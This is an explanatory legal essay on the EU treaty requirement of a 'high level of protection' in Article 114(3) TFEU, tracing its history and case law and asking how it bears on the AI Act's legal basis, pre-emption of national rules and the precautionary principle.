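# The EU treaty requirement of a "high level of protection" and the AI Act

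## What does Article 114(3) require, and where did it come from?

The European Union can legislate only where its member states have given it the power in the EU treaties, a rule called the principle of conferral. Every EU law therefore needs a legal basis, meaning a treaty article that authorises it, and the European Court of Justice can annul a law that lacks a valid one. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is among the most heavily used legal bases. Its first paragraph allows the EU to harmonise national laws, or replace differing national rules with common EU ones, in order to build a single internal market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes such laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt them. The AI Act of 2024, which sets conditions for selling and using AI systems in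 the EU, was made this way.

Article 114(3) requires the Commission to start from "a high level of protection" when a proposal under that article concerns health, safety, the environment or consumers. The AI Act repeats the phrase and extends it to fundamental rights, which Article 114(3) does not mention. It is unclear what a court can do with the phrase, though it sounds demanding. The leading cases come from banking, pesticides and industrial chemicals.

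### The wording

Under the first sentence of Article 114(3) in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the Commission "will take as a base a high level of protection" in its internal-market proposals on health, safety, environmental protection and consumer protection. A base is a starting point, so the duty applies to the Commission's draft, which Parliament and the Council may rewrite heavily before they agree. "Will" is also softer than the verb in paragraph 1, under which Parliament and the Council "shall" adopt harmonising measures.

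The Court has given little weight to that soft wording. In *British American Tobacco*, a 2002 judgment on a tobacco directive, it said the article explicitly requires the EU to ensure a high level of human health protection. The legal scholar Delphine Misonne (2023) points out in *High Level of (Environmental) Protection* that the article does not use those words. The judges had read Article 114 together with the treaty's chapter on health, which uses stronger language.

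Under the second sentence, Parliament and the Council, within their respective powers, "will also seek to achieve this objective". Since they only have to seek it, they arguably comply even if they try and then compromise. Article 114(3) places no duty on member states or companies, and it gives citizens no right to a particular level of safety.

When choosing the level of protection, the Commission must take account "in particular of any new development based on scientific facts". New findings can support a lower level as well as a higher one, since research may show that a danger is smaller than people feared. The phrase does not settle what to do while the science is still uncertain. The precautionary principle addresses that question, and the treaty names it in the environment chapter but not in Article 114.

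Article 114(3)'s list of four interests does not include privacy, equal treatment or free expression. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union still protects these rights. It has the same legal force as the treaties and binds the EU institutions in everything they do. But a judge who applies the Charter normally asks whether a law restricts a right without sufficient justification, not whether it provides a high level of protection, which Article 114(3) requires only for the interests it lists.

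### From the Single European Act to Lisbon

The European Community, the EU's predecessor, could at first harmonise national laws for the common market only if every member government agreed. A government with strict standards could therefore veto any measure that threatened them. The Single European Act, a treaty that the member states signed in February 1986, ended this veto for most internal-market laws when it took effect in July 1987. Those laws could then pass with a qualified majority, meaning a weighted majority of the governments' votes.

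States with strict standards feared that the others would outvote them and lower those standards. Misonne calls the high-level wording "a defensive reaction to European integration". In *The Importance of Setting a Target* (2015), Misonne records a failed proposal for a selective veto, under which a law would have needed the formal consent of whichever state had the highest standard of protection. The worried governments instead got a commitment about the Commission's drafts and a limited way to keep stricter national rules.

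The member states made the same bargain again at Maastricht in 1992, giving up unanimity for much of environmental policy and making a high level of protection an aim of that policy as a whole. The Maastricht Treaty also added articles on public health and consumer protection with similar language. The Amsterdam Treaty, which took effect in 1999, gave the internal-market clause its present form by adding the reference to scientific facts and the sentence about Parliament and Council. Until then, the clause had bound only the Commission. In 2009, the Lisbon Treaty renumbered the article as 114 and gave the Charter the same legal force as the treaties.

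These are the main sister clauses, with the words that carry the obligation:

| Provision | Interest | Obligation | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 168(1) TFEU | Human health | A high level "shall be ensured" | All EU policies and activities |
| Article 169(1) TFEU | Consumers | The EU "shall contribute" to protecting them, in order to ensure a high level | Consumers' health, safety, economic interests and information |
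| Article 191(2) TFEU | Environment | Policy "shall aim at" a high level | Environmental policy |
| Article 35, Charter | Human health | A high level "shall be ensured" | All EU policies and activities |
| Article 37, Charter | Environment | A high level "must be integrated" | EU policies |
| Article 38, Charter | Consumers | Policies "shall ensure" a high level | EU policies |

Most of these verbs are firmer than "take as a base", but the difference matters less because the Court tends to read the clauses together. Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General (a member of the Court who gives an independent opinion before the judges rule), has argued that the environmental provisions express one common principle, and Misonne finds that the case law does not closely follow the exact wording of each article. The provisions on health, consumers and the environment can therefore support a stronger reading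 of Article 114(3). They offer less support on safety, which appears in the table only as an interest of consumers, and none on fundamental rights in general.

### How high is "high"?

Two judgments from the 1990s supply most of the answer, and neither concerned the internal-market clause itself.

The first was about bank deposits. In May 1994 Parliament and Council adopted a directive (a law that member states carry out through national rules) requiring nearly every bank to join a deposit guarantee scheme. Each scheme would repay a depositor up to 20,000 ECU, the unit of account before the euro, if the money became unavailable. Germany voted against the directive and then sued, partly over a rule known as the export prohibition. Until the end of 1999, the rule barred a bank's branch in another member state from offering depositors more cover than the host country's own scheme did. German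 banks with branches in countries with lower cover had to cut their guarantees there. Germany argued that this harmed savers and breached the treaty objective of a high level of consumer protection.

The European Court of Justice rejected the argument in *Federal Republic of Germany v European Parliament and Council* (1997). Consumer protection was only one of the Community's objectives, and the directive also served the freedom of banks to do business across borders. A high level of protection had to accompany that freedom, but no treaty provision obliged the legislature to adopt the highest level found in any one member state. Although some savers might lose under the export prohibition, depositors in the Community as a whole gained considerably. Before the directive, some states had no scheme, and most existing schemes left out customers of foreign banks' branches.

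The Court's Advocate General, Philippe Léger, had argued that the high-level standard could not govern the directive because consumer protection was not the directive's main objective. As Misonne notes, the judges applied the standard anyway. This helps anyone who wants to invoke it against laws with mixed aims, which include most internal-market laws.

The second judgment arose from a commercial dispute in Genoa. Safety Hi-Tech had agreed to sell another company, S. & T., a fire-fighting product made of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage the ozone layer. In August 1995 the buyer refused delivery because an EU regulation had just banned the use of HCFCs against fires. Safety Hi-Tech sued for payment before the local justice of the peace and argued that the regulation was invalid. It said the regulation failed to provide the high level of environmental protection that the treaty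 required, because it still allowed people to fight fires with halons, which do far more damage to ozone.

They declined. In *Safety Hi-Tech Srl v S. & T. Srl* (1998), the European Court of Justice found the level of protection high because the ban went further than the Community's obligations under the Montreal Protocol, the international agreement on ozone-depleting substances. The court added that the level "does not necessarily have to be the highest that is technically possible", and recalled that the environment chapter lets member states keep or introduce stricter measures. Even if the legislature had acted unlawfully in leaving halons alone, that would not have invalidated the ban on HCFCs. There was also a practical reason to treat the two differently, because water, powder and inert gases could replace HCFCs, while nothing else could put out fires in small spaces the way halons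 could.

In each case the judges compared the law with an external benchmark. The deposit directive improved on the earlier position across the Community, and the ozone regulation exceeded an international commitment. The Court has said that a legislature may set a level of protection below the maximum, but it has not said how far below. Misonne complains that readers drop the words "not necessarily" and treat the *Safety Hi-Tech* sentence as an invitation to choose a weaker option. She concedes that there is still no clear concept of a level that is not high.

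### How closely courts look

Both judgments depended as much on how strictly the European Court of Justice reviews legislation as on the meaning of "high". When Parliament and Council make a complex policy choice, the Court looks only for a manifest error, meaning an obvious mistake of assessment. In *Safety Hi-Tech* it explained that its review is limited because environmental legislation has to balance several objectives and apply complicated criteria. In the deposit case the legislature had to predict uncertain effects in a complex market, and the Court would not substitute its own prediction. It would intervene only if the choice was manifestly incorrect or burdened some businesses out of all proportion to its benefits.

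The second of those tests is part of proportionality, the rule that an EU measure must be suitable for its aim, go no further than necessary, and impose burdens in keeping with that aim. The high-level standard helps the legislature here, because a more ambitious aim can justify heavier restrictions. Misonne quotes Francis Jacobs, a former Advocate General, to the effect that accepting a higher level of protection means accepting more restrictive measures. The standard therefore makes it harder for a company to challenge an EU law as too strict. Someone who thinks the law is too lax can also invoke the standard but still has to prove an obvious mistake, so it has been more useful for defending strict laws than for challenging weak ones.

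The Commission's decisions are harder to defend in court when it acts alone under powers that an existing law gives it. In December 2003 it added paraquat, one of the world's most widely used weedkillers, to the list of substances that the Community allowed in pesticides. Sweden, one of thirteen countries that had banned paraquat, sued. The Court of First Instance (2007), then the EU's lower court, annulled the listing. The Commission's reports had not assessed the scientific literature on a possible link between paraquat and Parkinson's disease. In a Guatemalan field study, one worker who used the product under the proposed conditions had absorbed 118% of the acceptable exposure, although the rules prohibited any excess. The producers had proposed 14 types of use, but the Commission had examined only one for its effects on hares and one for its effects on bird embryos, and gave no reason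 for leaving out the rest. The Institute for European Environmental Policy (IEEP, 2007) concluded that the court had found the Commission to have exceeded the limits of its discretion.

The Court took a similar line over DecaBDE, a flame retardant common in the plastic casings of electrical goods. Parliament and the Council had used the predecessor of Article 114 to adopt a directive banning a group of hazardous substances, including DecaBDE's chemical family, from new electrical equipment starting in July 2006. The Commission could grant exemptions only where replacing a substance was impracticable or likely to do more harm than good. In 2005 it exempted DecaBDE in all polymers because a risk assessment had found no present need for further measures to protect consumers, which was not a permitted reason. In *European Parliament and Kingdom of Denmark v Commission of the European Communities*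 (2008), the European Court of Justice held that the decision amounted to a general exemption, did not meet the legislature's conditions, and went against the purpose of the ban.

The contrast is easy to overstate. In both cases the judges could apply specific conditions set by legislation: an exposure limit, a required assessment, a list of permitted reasons. The aim of a high level of protection gave them grounds to read those conditions strictly, and according to Misonne the lower court treated the paraquat listing as a substantial breach of the principle itself. But when judges review legislation adopted by Parliament and Council, they can test it only against the treaty, which offers little guidance beyond the word "high".

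### Should review be stricter under Article 114?

Misonne argues that a challenge to a weak law is more likely to succeed under Article 114 than under the environment chapter. Article 193 TFEU lets any member state adopt stricter protection than an EU environmental law requires, but a weak internal-market law may prevent states from going further, leaving everyone in the EU with weak protection. On this view, a common standard that set protection across the EU at the lowest national level, or that cut it drastically, could be a sign of manifest error.

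The treaty text supports the premise. Under Article 114(4), a state may keep an existing stricter rule on grounds of certain major needs, such as public security or human health, or to protect the environment or the working environment. Introducing a new one is harder, because paragraph 5 requires new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU measure. The Commission then has six months to approve or reject the rule, which counts as approved if the Commission does neither. Neither paragraph lists consumer protection as a separate ground. The history also supports Misonne's argument, since governments obtained the clause in exchange for giving up a veto that would have blocked this kind of levelling down.

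The case law is less helpful. The export prohibition in the deposit case was itself a ceiling that made some savers worse off, and the Court still reviewed it lightly. One can answer that the ceiling was temporary, that it applied only to branches abroad, and that states remained free to offer generous cover at home. The judges in *Safety Hi-Tech* also found the level of protection high because the ban exceeded the Community's international obligations. They cited the states' freedom to go further only to support the separate point that the level need not be the highest possible, so it is doubtful how much the outcome depended on that freedom. The lower EU court has since repeated the "not necessarily the highest" formula in *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, two 2002 cases about human health. As Misonne acknowledges, the environment chapter's freedom to add stricter rules was not available in that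 field.

The argument also depends more on the particular law than on the treaty article behind it. Some internal-market laws expressly let member states give consumers more protection, so they too set only minimum standards. The argument has real force only against maximum harmonisation, meaning common rules that member states may neither relax nor tighten.

Misonne names no judgment that annulled a law passed by Parliament and the Council for protecting people too little, and accepts that stricter review would catch only the most obvious cases. Misonne's reasoning is sound but remains a prediction. It would also be hard to apply to the AI Act, because few member states had their own AI laws before 2024 and a challenger would struggle to show that the Act had lowered any state's standard of protection.

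## Can a power to build a single market support a law on safety and fundamental rights?

Article 114 authorises common rules that serve the internal market. It gives the EU no general power to protect health or fundamental rights, and paragraph 3 concerns only how protective the internal market rules should be. Parliament and the Council therefore had to explain how the AI Act, which addresses harmful software, would also serve the internal market.

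### The Act's stated purpose

Under Article 1, the AI Act is meant to make the internal market work better and to encourage the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. It is also meant to give people's health, safety and fundamental rights a high level of protection. The reasons are given in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede a law's binding articles. According to recital 3, AI systems circulate easily across borders, and some member states had "already explored" national rules to make them safe and trustworthy. Diverging rules could split the market and leave companies less certain of the law. Recital 3 therefore calls for uniform obligations across the EU and a "consistent and high level of protection". Recital 8 adds that AI systems should benefit from the free movement of goods and services under these common rules.

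Recital 3 of the AI Act and the section on legal basis in the explanatory memorandum to the Commission's 2021 proposal both cite Article 114 without a paragraph number. The omission makes no legal difference, because paragraph 3 applies to every Commission proposal under Article 114 that concerns the interests it lists.

### When a market law may pursue other aims

The European Court of Justice faced the problem in 1991, in a case about factories that make titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The Commission had proposed a directive on their waste under the internal-market article. The Council changed the legal basis to the environment article, which at that time required unanimity and gave Parliament only a right to be consulted. The Commission sued the Council over the change and won.

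The Court found in *Titanium Dioxide* that the directive served equally to reduce pollution and to even out competition between factories whose costs differed because they had faced different waste rules. The directive could not rest on both the environmental and the internal-market articles, because the unanimity that the environmental article required in the Council would have undercut Parliament's stronger role under the internal-market procedure. The Court chose the internal-market article, partly because the clause that is now Article 114(3) required the Commission to aim for a high level of environmental protection in its market proposals. The judges reasoned that market laws could therefore pursue environmental goals.

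The Court of Justice limited the internal-market power in *Tobacco Advertising I* (2000), when it upheld Germany's challenge and annulled a directive that banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco. Parliament and the Council had based the directive on the treaty's internal-market article because the health chapter ruled out harmonising national health laws as such. The Court held that the article confers no general power to regulate the market. A measure must genuinely improve the market by removing obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition, and differences between national laws are not enough on their own. A law may also prevent future obstacles, but those obstacles must be likely and the law must be designed to prevent them, as Marušić explains in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*.

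The Court accepted that different national rules on tobacco advertising in newspapers and magazines could hinder trade, because these publications cross borders. But it found that banning tobacco advertisements on posters, or on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, would not help trade in those items. The directive also did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it.

Under the same judgment, once a measure meets the market conditions, the legislature may use the article even if health protection is a decisive factor in its choices. Most later laws depend on this passage. A law's supporters can therefore care mainly about health, as long as the law has a real effect on the market.

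In *British American Tobacco* (2002) the Court upheld a directive that limited the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide yields of cigarettes, required larger health warnings and banned descriptions such as "light" and "mild". This directive did guarantee free movement for complying products. The judges again cited the high-level clause in support, this time reading it as stronger than its text. But they used that reading to uphold a strict law that tobacco companies had challenged, and nobody in the case argued that the law was too weak.

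### Applying the test to the AI Act

The AI Act has to be justified as a measure against future obstacles. Marušić considers the alternative justification, distortion of competition, unavailable because member states had only explored national rules. That is a thin basis for such a large regulation, but the case law does not require much more. In *Inuit II* (2015), Marušić notes, the Court held that a preamble need only indicate the general situation behind a measure, and need not identify the states whose rules caused the problem. In 2016 the Court also upheld the EU's ban on menthol cigarettes, which Poland had challenged, because national rules on flavoured tobacco were likely to diverge.

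The prediction is plausible for AI. A developer can sell the same program in every member state at little extra cost, unless each state requires its own tests and paperwork. The Act replaces these potential requirements with a single set. It also opens the whole market to systems that meet them, which the tobacco advertising directive failed to do for the products it covered. The rules on selling AI systems should pass the test comfortably.

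The Act looks more open to challenge where it covers untraded systems that an organisation develops for its own use, such as a ministry's in-house tool for assessing benefit claims. These resemble the café ashtrays. However, the Court held in *Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003) that a law with a valid internal-market basis need not have a link to cross-border trade in every situation it covers. That case concerned the 1995 Data Protection Directive and an Austrian requirement for public bodies to report high salaries to the state auditor. A challenger would probably have to show that a whole block of rules has no market function, rather than point to a few domestic uses.

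In September 2022 the Council's lawyers considered whether the Act needed Article 87(2) TFEU, which covers police cooperation, as a legal basis because police would use some of the systems it regulated. Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"* quotes their opinion at length. The lawyers found that the proposal followed "an internal market logic", with conditions for market entry, certification and CE marking, which manufacturers put on products to show that they conform to EU rules. None of its stated aims concerned public security. Police forces would have to comply when they used high-risk systems, but the lawyers treated that as an incidental effect, which does not determine a law's legal basis. They concluded that Article 114 was the only appropriate basis for the rules on high-risk systems, including those that police and courts use.

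The lawyers took a different view of the restrictions on biometric data, such as facial images. Those provisions aimed to protect personal data, which has its own legal basis in the treaty, Article 16. The lawyers considered this aim inseparable from the market aim and recommended using both articles. The obstacle in *Titanium Dioxide* did not arise, since both articles now follow the same legislative procedure. Under recital 3 of the final text, Article 16 is the basis only for data-protection rules on three law-enforcement uses of AI: remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and assessing the risk that individuals pose.

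The opinion does not bind the Court, and the assessment Statewatch quotes was of a draft that later changed. Parliament added, for example, a duty on some users of high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. That made the final Act look somewhat more like a law about rights than the draft the Council's lawyers had examined.

### Is the protection of rights the real aim?

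Critics can cite *Tobacco Advertising I* to argue that the Act's true purpose is to protect fundamental rights and that harmonisation is incidental. Marušić sets out this objection while defending the legal basis. The Act deals extensively with privacy, discrimination and human dignity, which rights instruments traditionally cover, and recital 6 says that AI must develop in accordance with the Charter and the EU's values. Article 19 TFEU provides a separate power to combat discrimination, but it requires unanimity in the Council. Using Article 114 avoids that requirement, so a government that lost the vote would have a motive to complain.

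The content of the Act weakens the objection. Marušić quotes the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, who describe the Act as a product safety instrument "heavily couched in fundamental rights language". On that description, the wording emphasises rights, but the Act works through technical documentation, conformity assessment and market surveillance. Almada and Petit also see a slight preference for safety over rights, and point out that Article 114 creates regulatory procedures rather than new rights obligations. These points make the Act easier to defend as a market law, though they are also reasons to doubt how well it protects people.

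Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, goes further and treats rights protection as a condition on building the market rather than an independent objective. He quotes the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, who describes rights as "something to keep in mind" while the EU builds a market for AI. The more firmly the Act's supporters insist that it is about the market, the less convincing it becomes as a law to protect people whom AI systems harm.

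Marušić tries to reconcile the aims by arguing that Article 114 now supports a "common regulated market", in which public interests are part of what the EU is building. A simpler answer comes from the menthol judgment, which Gill-Pedro cites for the principle that a law that genuinely serves the market may also promote other important objectives. The 1995 Data Protection Directive is a close precedent, because it rested on the internal-market article and expressly aimed to protect fundamental rights. The Court applied it for years without questioning that basis, though *Österreichischer Rundfunk* was a dispute about the directive's scope and not a direct challenge to its validity.

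Article 114(3) does not mention fundamental rights, and this still matters because in the health cases the Court could point to a clause that linked health to harmonisation. For fundamental rights it would have to rely on the Charter, which expressly does not extend the EU's powers. That should not invalidate the Act, because the EU's power to adopt it comes from the effect on trade, not from paragraph 3.

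The more serious consequence is that the high level of protection promised for fundamental rights comes from the Act itself, which Parliament and the Council can amend like any other law. Someone who challenged the Act for allowing dangerous medical software could invoke Article 114(3), but a challenge over discriminatory hiring software would have to show that the Act violated the Charter, which is a different and probably harder argument.

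### Hungary's challenge to the Media Freedom Act

Hungary has put a similar objection to the Court in another case. On 10 July 2024, it brought an action to annul the European Media Freedom Act, a regulation that also rests on Article 114 and protects editorial independence and journalists' sources, among other things (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-486/24*, 2024). In the plea that Liberties quotes in *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026), Hungary argues that the regulation does not govern the economic side of media services and that its true primary objective is to promote democracy and the rule of law.

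Liberties, a civil liberties group that opposes Hungary's case, replies that political interference is also an economic problem. State money for government-friendly outlets makes competition unfair, and several companies have had to leave national markets where conditions for foreign owners worsened. But Liberties concedes that safeguarding media freedom in itself is not a core objective of Article 114, and calls it "ancillary".

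The AI Act is easier to defend than the Media Freedom Act. National technical requirements for software are a familiar kind of trade barrier, while the link between editorial independence and cross-border trade takes more explaining. If the Court upheld the Media Freedom Act, a similar challenge to the AI Act would look weak. A victory for Hungary would threaten the AI Act only if the judges held that a strong aim of protecting EU values disqualifies even a law that helps the market, which would contradict the tobacco cases.

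The case was still pending on 27 January 2026, and its status since then is unclear. Wahl's *Hungary* (2026) records the defeat of Viktor Orbán's party in April and Péter Magyar's inauguration as prime minister in May. Liberties has asked whether Hungary will withdraw the action. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported in *EU Court Grants Hungary's Request to Withdraw Complaints* (2026) that Hungary withdrew two other cases against the EU in November, both about military aid to Ukraine.

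### The ceiling

Basing the AI Act on the EU's power over the internal market restricts member states that want more protection. Under the treaty, they can legislate in the internal market only to the extent that the EU has not done so, and they lose the power to regulate a matter once an EU law takes it over, an effect called pre-emption. Gill-Pedro describes the Act's rules for providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, as both "a floor and a ceiling". He relies on recital 1, under which the Act prevents national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI systems unless it expressly authorises them.

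*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's main effect is to deregulate, because it occupies almost the entire policy space for AI systems but imposes substantive obligations on only a fraction of them. A system outside the regulated categories could face no specific duty under the common standard, and a state that found this inadequate might be unable to add one. General laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination, would still apply. How far the Act pre-empts other state laws will depend on the courts, since a recital can guide the reading of a law but cannot create a prohibition by itself.

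The article presents this as an observation about the Act, not a criticism of harmonisation. But it gives some support to Misonne's case for stricter review of market laws that prevent states from setting higher standards.

### A stricter test for hiring software

Suppose the postponed high-risk rules have taken effect and a member state is worried about software that ranks job applicants. The Act classes such software as high-risk and requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The state wants a numerical limit, so it passes a law that lets providers sell a hiring tool only after they show, on a national test, that it wrongly rejects no more than 2% of qualified applicants in any age or ethnic group.

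A provider whose tool already complies with the Act would argue that the state's law is pre-empted, and probably win. The 2% limit is an extra condition for selling a product that the EU has already regulated, so the state would need an exception in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*.

Article 114(4) only lets states keep rules they already had, so it does not cover new ones. Even an older rule would need one of the listed grounds, which do not include discrimination. The state might invoke public policy, which is listed. In 2004 the Court accepted human dignity as a public-policy ground when it allowed a German city to ban a game that simulated killing people, but that case did not involve an exception from harmonised EU rules.

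Article 114(5) covers new rules, but this rule could hardly meet its conditions. The state might produce new scientific evidence of bias, but it would also have to connect that evidence to the working environment, although the applicants do not yet work there, and show that the problem is specific to its territory. Software sold across Europe is unlikely to discriminate in only one country.

If the state notified its law anyway, paragraph 6 would require the Commission to check for arbitrary discrimination, disguised restrictions on trade and obstacles to the functioning of the internal market. The Commission can extend its six-month deadline by up to six months in complex cases that pose no danger to human health. If it approved the law, it would immediately have to consider whether to propose changing the EU rules. Like the high-level clause, these exceptions do not mention fundamental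 rights, so none is written for a state that considers the protection of rights too weak.

The state has other options, though none gives it the 2% rule for all hiring tools:

- **Acting against one product.** Under Article 79 of the Act, a national authority can investigate a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and can order its withdrawal if it breaks the Act's rules. Gill-Pedro expects the Court to read this power narrowly. If the provider followed the official technical standards, the authority must also rebut a presumption that the system complies.
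- **Regulating employers.** Article 114(2) excludes employed persons' rights and interests from the harmonisation power. Article 2(11) of the Act correspondingly lets states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. It is uncertain whether unsuccessful applicants count as workers, and a provider could object that a ban on using untested tools is a product requirement in disguise.

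### Can users of AI systems do more?

Gill-Pedro finds more freedom in the rules for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services and certain lenders and insurers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they deploy most of the types of high-risk system listed in the Act. Parliament had wanted this duty to cover all deployers of high-risk systems, but the final negotiations narrowed it. Gill-Pedro argues that the duty is only a minimum, since nobody has to deploy an AI system. A public authority that may refuse a system may also examine it more thoroughly than the Act requires.

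Gill-Pedro supports this with an analogy to *Keck*, a 1993 judgment on the free movement of goods. The Court held that national rules on "selling arrangements", meaning how traders sell goods, generally fall outside the treaty's ban on trade restrictions if they treat domestic and imported goods alike. He places a deployer's decision in the same category because it leaves the product free to circulate.

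The simpler point about refusal is more persuasive than the analogy. *Keck* concerned sales, and the Court has been stricter about rules on use. In 2009 it found that an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers restricted trade, and upheld it only on road safety grounds. Recital 1 also mentions restrictions on use. A ministry that rejects one hiring tool after a careful assessment is choosing what to buy, but a national order forbidding every public body to use tools that fail the 2% test would look much more like a condition for entering the market.

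His argument is therefore compatible with the broad pre-emption that *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* describes. That article concerns states' power to make rules for others, while Gill-Pedro's argument mainly concerns public authorities' own decisions about AI. In the hiring example, the state could probably apply its stricter standard when a ministry recruits its own staff. A private company could still use the rejected tool, and its applicants would have whatever protection the AI Act and ordinary discrimination law gave them.

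## Does a high level of protection bring the precautionary principle into the AI Act?

The precautionary principle lets EU institutions take protective measures while scientists are still unsure whether a risk exists or how serious it is. The principle appears in Article 191(2) TFEU, on environmental policy, but not in Article 114, so any duty of precaution behind the AI Act must come from case law.

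### How the courts connected them

The European Court of Justice linked the precautionary principle to a high level of protection in a dispute over cockle fishing. Dutch authorities had licensed boats to dredge cockles mechanically in the Waddenzee, a protected coastal area, and two conservation groups challenged the licences. The Habitats Directive, an EU nature conservation law, lets authorities approve a project that may significantly affect such a site only after establishing that it will not damage the site.

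In its *Judgment of 7. 9. 2004 — Case C-127/02* (2004), usually called *Waddenzee*, the European Court of Justice read that condition strictly. According to the summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, authorities could approve the fishing only if no reasonable scientific doubt remained that it was harmless. In a passage that Misonne quotes, the judges relied on precaution, which they called "one of the foundations of the high level of protection" in environmental policy.

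The 2019 judgment in *Blaise* matters more for Article 114 because it concerned health. Activists faced trial in south-west France over a protest against glyphosate weedkillers in local shops. According to *Fact or Fiction* (Paulini, 2020), they said they had wanted to warn shops and customers, and they invoked the precautionary principle in their defence. The French court asked whether the EU's pesticides regulation complied with that principle.

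The Court of Justice held that the legislature had to respect the precautionary principle when it adopted pesticide rules, to ensure a high level of protection of human health. It added that the principle also applies to EU health measures adopted under internal-market policy. It then reviewed the pesticide regulation only for manifest error, found none and left the regulation in place.

The precautionary principle therefore binds the legislature where the AI Act protects health, for example in its rules on software that helps doctors read scans. *Blaise* does not settle whether the principle also binds the legislature on privacy or discrimination, because the Court derived the duty from the treaty and Charter clauses on health, which have no equivalent for fundamental rights in general. Parliament and the Council may take precautions to protect those rights, but it is doubtful that they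 have to.

### The test

*Pfizer* (2002) is the leading case on what precaution requires. Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Some scientists feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people and make related human medicines useless. Nobody had proved this, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the product. The Council withdrew the EU authorisation anyway. Virginiamycin's producer, Pfizer, sued, and the Court of First Instance rejected all its claims, according to the UN Environment Programme's case summary.

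The Commission had set out its own conditions in a communication in 2000, which Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, summarise. Combined with *Pfizer*, they give roughly this procedure:

1. Experts carry out a scientific assessment that is as complete as possible. They identify the hazard, describe it, estimate people's exposure and characterise the resulting risk. Gaps at any of these points add to the uncertainty.
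2. The assessment must show more than a hypothetical risk. Conclusive proof is unnecessary, but "mere conjecture" is not enough, in the words of *Pfizer* that the case note *Precautionary Principle* quotes.
3. The political institutions decide how much risk society should accept. They may not insist on zero risk.
4. They choose a proportionate measure that does not discriminate and is consistent with their treatment of similar risks. They also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing.
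5. They review the measure as knowledge grows.

The high level of protection applies at step 3. In *Pfizer* the court said that the institutions had to take account of their treaty duty to protect health when they decided which risks were unacceptable. A higher level of protection lowers the threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so the institutions can act on a smaller or less certain danger.

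The two ideas are still distinct. As Misonne explains, precaution always involves uncertainty, while the high-level requirement concerns how ambitious protection must be and applies whether or not there is uncertainty. In the tobacco cases, nobody needed precaution to justify health warnings because the harm from smoking was well established, and the dispute was about how far the EU could go to reduce that harm. In the virginiamycin case, the institutions first had to show that they could act at all on incomplete evidence.

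### Where the principle appears in EU texts on AI

The AI Act does not mention the precautionary principle. Vargas and De Gregorio observe that the EU has not formally invoked it in a decade of digital policy, which also includes its laws on data protection and online platforms.

Parliament showed some interest in the precautionary principle in 2017, when it adopted a resolution on robotics with a model code of conduct for engineers. Under the code, researchers were to follow the principle and take precautions in proportion to the level of protection. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had a different emphasis, with the "twin objectives" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the associated risks (quoted in Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2023, *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*).

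European Commission guidance has since brought precaution closer to the Act. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, discuss the ban on AI systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm. To decide which harm is significant, the Commission reads the Act's "high level of protection" together with Article 191(2) TFEU and concludes that authorities should consider indirect and systemic harms as well as immediate ones.

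Gulotta (2026), in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, calls this the Commission's first reference to the precautionary principle in relation to AI. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim, also lists the principle among the points the Commission stressed.

That infers a lot from the passage, which does not use the word "precautionary". Article 191(2) also contains several other principles, including preventive action, and the Commission's conclusion concerns which kinds of harm count, not how certain they must be. In Gulotta's favour, the Commission cites *Waddenzee* in the preceding paragraph. But it does not explain why a treaty article on the environment should guide a law on AI, and the guidelines are non-binding, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*.

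The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explicitly refers to the precautionary principle. The Code helps developers of models that can perform many different tasks to comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with making biological weapons. Developers who sign that chapter recognise that the precautionary principle has an important role where scientific data are too scarce or too poor for a complete assessment. They also accept that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when looking for these risks.

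This is close to the situation in *Pfizer*, which also involved a serious physical danger and incomplete evidence. However, the statement is in the chapter's introductory recitals rather than its commitments, and developers can choose not to sign.

### Is the Act precautionary without saying so?

There is a good case that a high level of protection brings the precautionary principle into the AI Act. The Act bans some practices before anyone has suffered harm, and providers must show that high-risk systems meet its requirements before selling them. If a developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act also presumes that the model has the capabilities that create systemic risk, so the Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. Vargas and De Gregorio accept that the prohibitions and this threshold contain elements of precaution.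 Gulotta finds a similar logic in the arrangements for updating the Act with advice from independent scientists.

But acting early does not by itself make a law precautionary. Car makers must fit seat belts before a crash happens, though there is no scientific uncertainty about the danger of crashes. EU environmental law calls this preventive action and lists it separately from precaution. Most product safety rules are preventive in this sense, so the Act's checks before sale are weak evidence that it is precautionary. The training threshold is better evidence because it responds to uncertainty about what a model can do.

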